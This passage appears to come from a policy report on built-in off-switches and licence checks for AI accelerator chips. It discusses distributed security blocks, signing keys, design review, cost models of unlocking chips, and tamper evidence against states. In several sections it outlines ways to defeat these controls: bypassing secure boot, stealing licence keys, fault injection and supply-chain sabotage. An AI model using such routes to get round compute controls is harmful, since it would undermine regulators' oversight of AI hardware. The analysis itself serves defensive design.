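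Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version would take six months. He expected the off-switch to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to detect a particular kind of work. The chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used, but an owner could restore ordinary flash memory to an earlier state. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences in fuses, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare.

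This whole design depends on secure boot, because an owner who gets past it can run firmware with no licence check. A chip might also stay exploitable forever if its owner refuses an update that fixes a known flaw in the official firmware.

CNAS proposed a dedicated security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had an up-to-date licence and current firmware, so the owner would have to install security fixes to keep using it. This closes a gap in the firmware design, but makes the module a single point of failure. If an attacker can disable the module or forge its approval signal, the rest of the accelerator has no protection.

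Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tried to remove the single point of failure by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has its own allowance and controls an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, which it stops if the allowance reaches zero. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

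If the attacks were independent and each worked 99 per cent of the time, the chance of defeating all the blocks on a chip with 1,000 of them would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. But a mistake in the design of the blocks could let an attacker defeat them all in the same way. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography or none.

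A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that so few transistors would be enough once designers add protection against side-channel attacks and fault injection. Side-channel attacks are less of a concern for Petrie's main design, because its blocks contain no secret key to steal. Even if protection against fault injection doubled the blocks' size, they would use only about 1 per cent of the chip. Getting Nvidia to redesign its accelerators around the blocks would probably be harder than fitting them on the chip.

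### Stolen keys and wrongful shutdowns

In all three designs, the key that signs licences is a new target outside the chip. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Spreading blocks across the chip would not help, because every block would accept those licences. Petrie suggests requiring several organisations to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

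If every copy of the key were lost or destroyed, the chips would stop permanently when their licences ran out. Regulators therefore need backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen. They also need another way to deliver licences, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device, in case the normal connection fails.

Faulty hardware could also shut down lawful users. If a chip had 10,000 blocks and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly disabling its circuit, about 1 per cent of chips would have at least one such fault. Petrie argues that chip makers already manage this risk in a chip's other circuits. This argument is reasonable for ordinary manufacturing defects, but a licence system has to work in every block at once, and a design error might not appear until the first renewal.

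The hardest risk to remove is abuse by the issuer. A government that controls the licences could withhold them during a trade dispute or favour its own companies. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives another country this power, and notes that the IAEA can't remotely shut down a nuclear plant. Requiring signatures from several governments helps, but the chips turn off if too few sign. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them could stop every accelerator. If only two must sign, it would take four governments to stop them, but a thief would need only two keys.

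### What outside review can establish

Both sides of an agreement would want to inspect the part of the chip that enforces it. Petrie and Aarne name two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points. Caliptra is intended to sit inside larger data-centre chips. As published, neither can count training operations or enforce licences, so designers would have to add those functions and have them reviewed as well.

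Reviewers with the full design can look for undocumented commands and check that the chip verifies a file before acting on it. The Starbleed and JustSTART flaws were mistakes of this kind. For the most critical parts, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a design follows a stated rule. Rival governments can each repeat the work, so they don't need a laboratory they all trust.

A design review can't prove that the factory built the reviewed design, or that the manufacturer kept no copies of the keys it put into the chips. It also reveals little about physical behaviour, because two chips with the same published logic may react differently to a voltage disturbance, depending on how the manufacturer laid out the circuits. Even a perfect root of trust can't control an accelerator that can run without it.

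Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to check the finished product. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. The Guarantee Processor could run on an FPGA, whose regular structure is easier to inspect, though the history of Xilinx's chips shows that the circuits that load an FPGA's configuration need just as much scrutiny. Alternatively, three manufacturers could each supply a processor, and the system would act on the majority result. This would protect against one flawed processor, but not against two with the same flaw.

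The enclosure's design is harder to disclose safely. Petrie and Aarne say that makers of the best existing enclosures publish little about how their products detect tampering, probably because secrecy helps protect them. A treaty partner would want to see these details before trusting the enclosure, but could then use them to plan an attack.

### The cost of unlocking a chip

A breakable off-switch can still be adequate if breaking it costs more than the chip is worth to the attacker. As with any class break, the average cost per chip is F/N + c, where F is the fixed cost, N is the number of chips and c is the additional cost per chip. Suppose F is $10 million and c is $5,000. An attacker with 100 chips would pay $105,000 per chip, far more than most accelerators are worth, but one with 10,000 chips would pay only $6,000 per chip, or $60 million in total.

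Designers try to raise c because a large owner can spread F over many chips. If they made the attack ten times harder to develop, the owner of 10,000 chips would pay $15,000 each, but someone with 100,000 would still pay only $6,000. If they made it ten times harder to apply, it would cost at least $50,000 a chip however many the attacker had. If an unlocked chip is worth V to its owner, the attack pays when

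N > F/(V − c)

For V = $20,000 in the original example, that means 667 chips or more. If c is higher than V, the attack never pays.

Making failed attacks destroy the chip raises c. If an accelerator costs $30,000 and half the attempts ruin it, each success takes on average two attempts at $5,000 and one ruined accelerator, so c rises from $5,000 to $40,000. Spreading security blocks across the chip also raises c for physical attacks, because the attacker must repeat delicate work thousands of times. But c is close to zero for a stolen licence key or a flaw that software can exploit. These routes need separate protection, since an attacker will choose the cheapest route available.

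The model covers only attackers who want to save money. A government might pay $105,000 a chip for a military project, or open one accelerator at any price to copy the key inside.

### Tamper evidence against a state

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they think they can hide it, from overt ones, who don't mind being discovered. Their example of a covert adversary is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped the company cheat in emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort, or thousands if it had openly abandoned the agreement.

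Ansari argues for tamper evidence partly because physical attacks are hard to carry out at scale. A national laboratory may be able to edit the circuits of one chip, but editing thousands would be economically implausible. For companies and criminal groups, cheating would cost more than complying. A state could afford to cheat but would risk leaving evidence for inspectors. Tamper evidence is also easier to build than an enclosure that destroys the chip.

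Petrie and Aarne themselves think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they admit that nobody can say how much it would cost per device. A state that helps design or manufacture the system could also plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that fails against one type of laser. An attack might then leave no evidence, because the inspectors would be looking for damage that never occurred. Ansari agrees that sabotage in the supply chain is the more serious threat from states, since it can affect a whole production run.

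Both arguments can be right, because they concern different numbers of chips. A state that can break any one accelerator in a laboratory still can't unlock 100,000 of them unless it finds a shortcut. Tamper evidence is therefore a sensible standard for a rule that the owner can break only by altering many chips, if inspectors can visit. It is too weak where one extracted key is enough to break the rule, as might be the case for the flexHEG count. Designers should change such a system so that one device can't certify work done by thousands, instead of relying on every enclosure to resist tampering.

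Once a state has openly left the agreement, the other parties need to know how long its accelerators will stay locked, not whether it has tampered with them. If unlocking one takes a week on a specialised machine, a state with 20 machines would need almost ten years to unlock 10,000 chips, by which time they would be obsolete. If the state has found a flaw that software can exploit, it could unlock them all in an afternoon.
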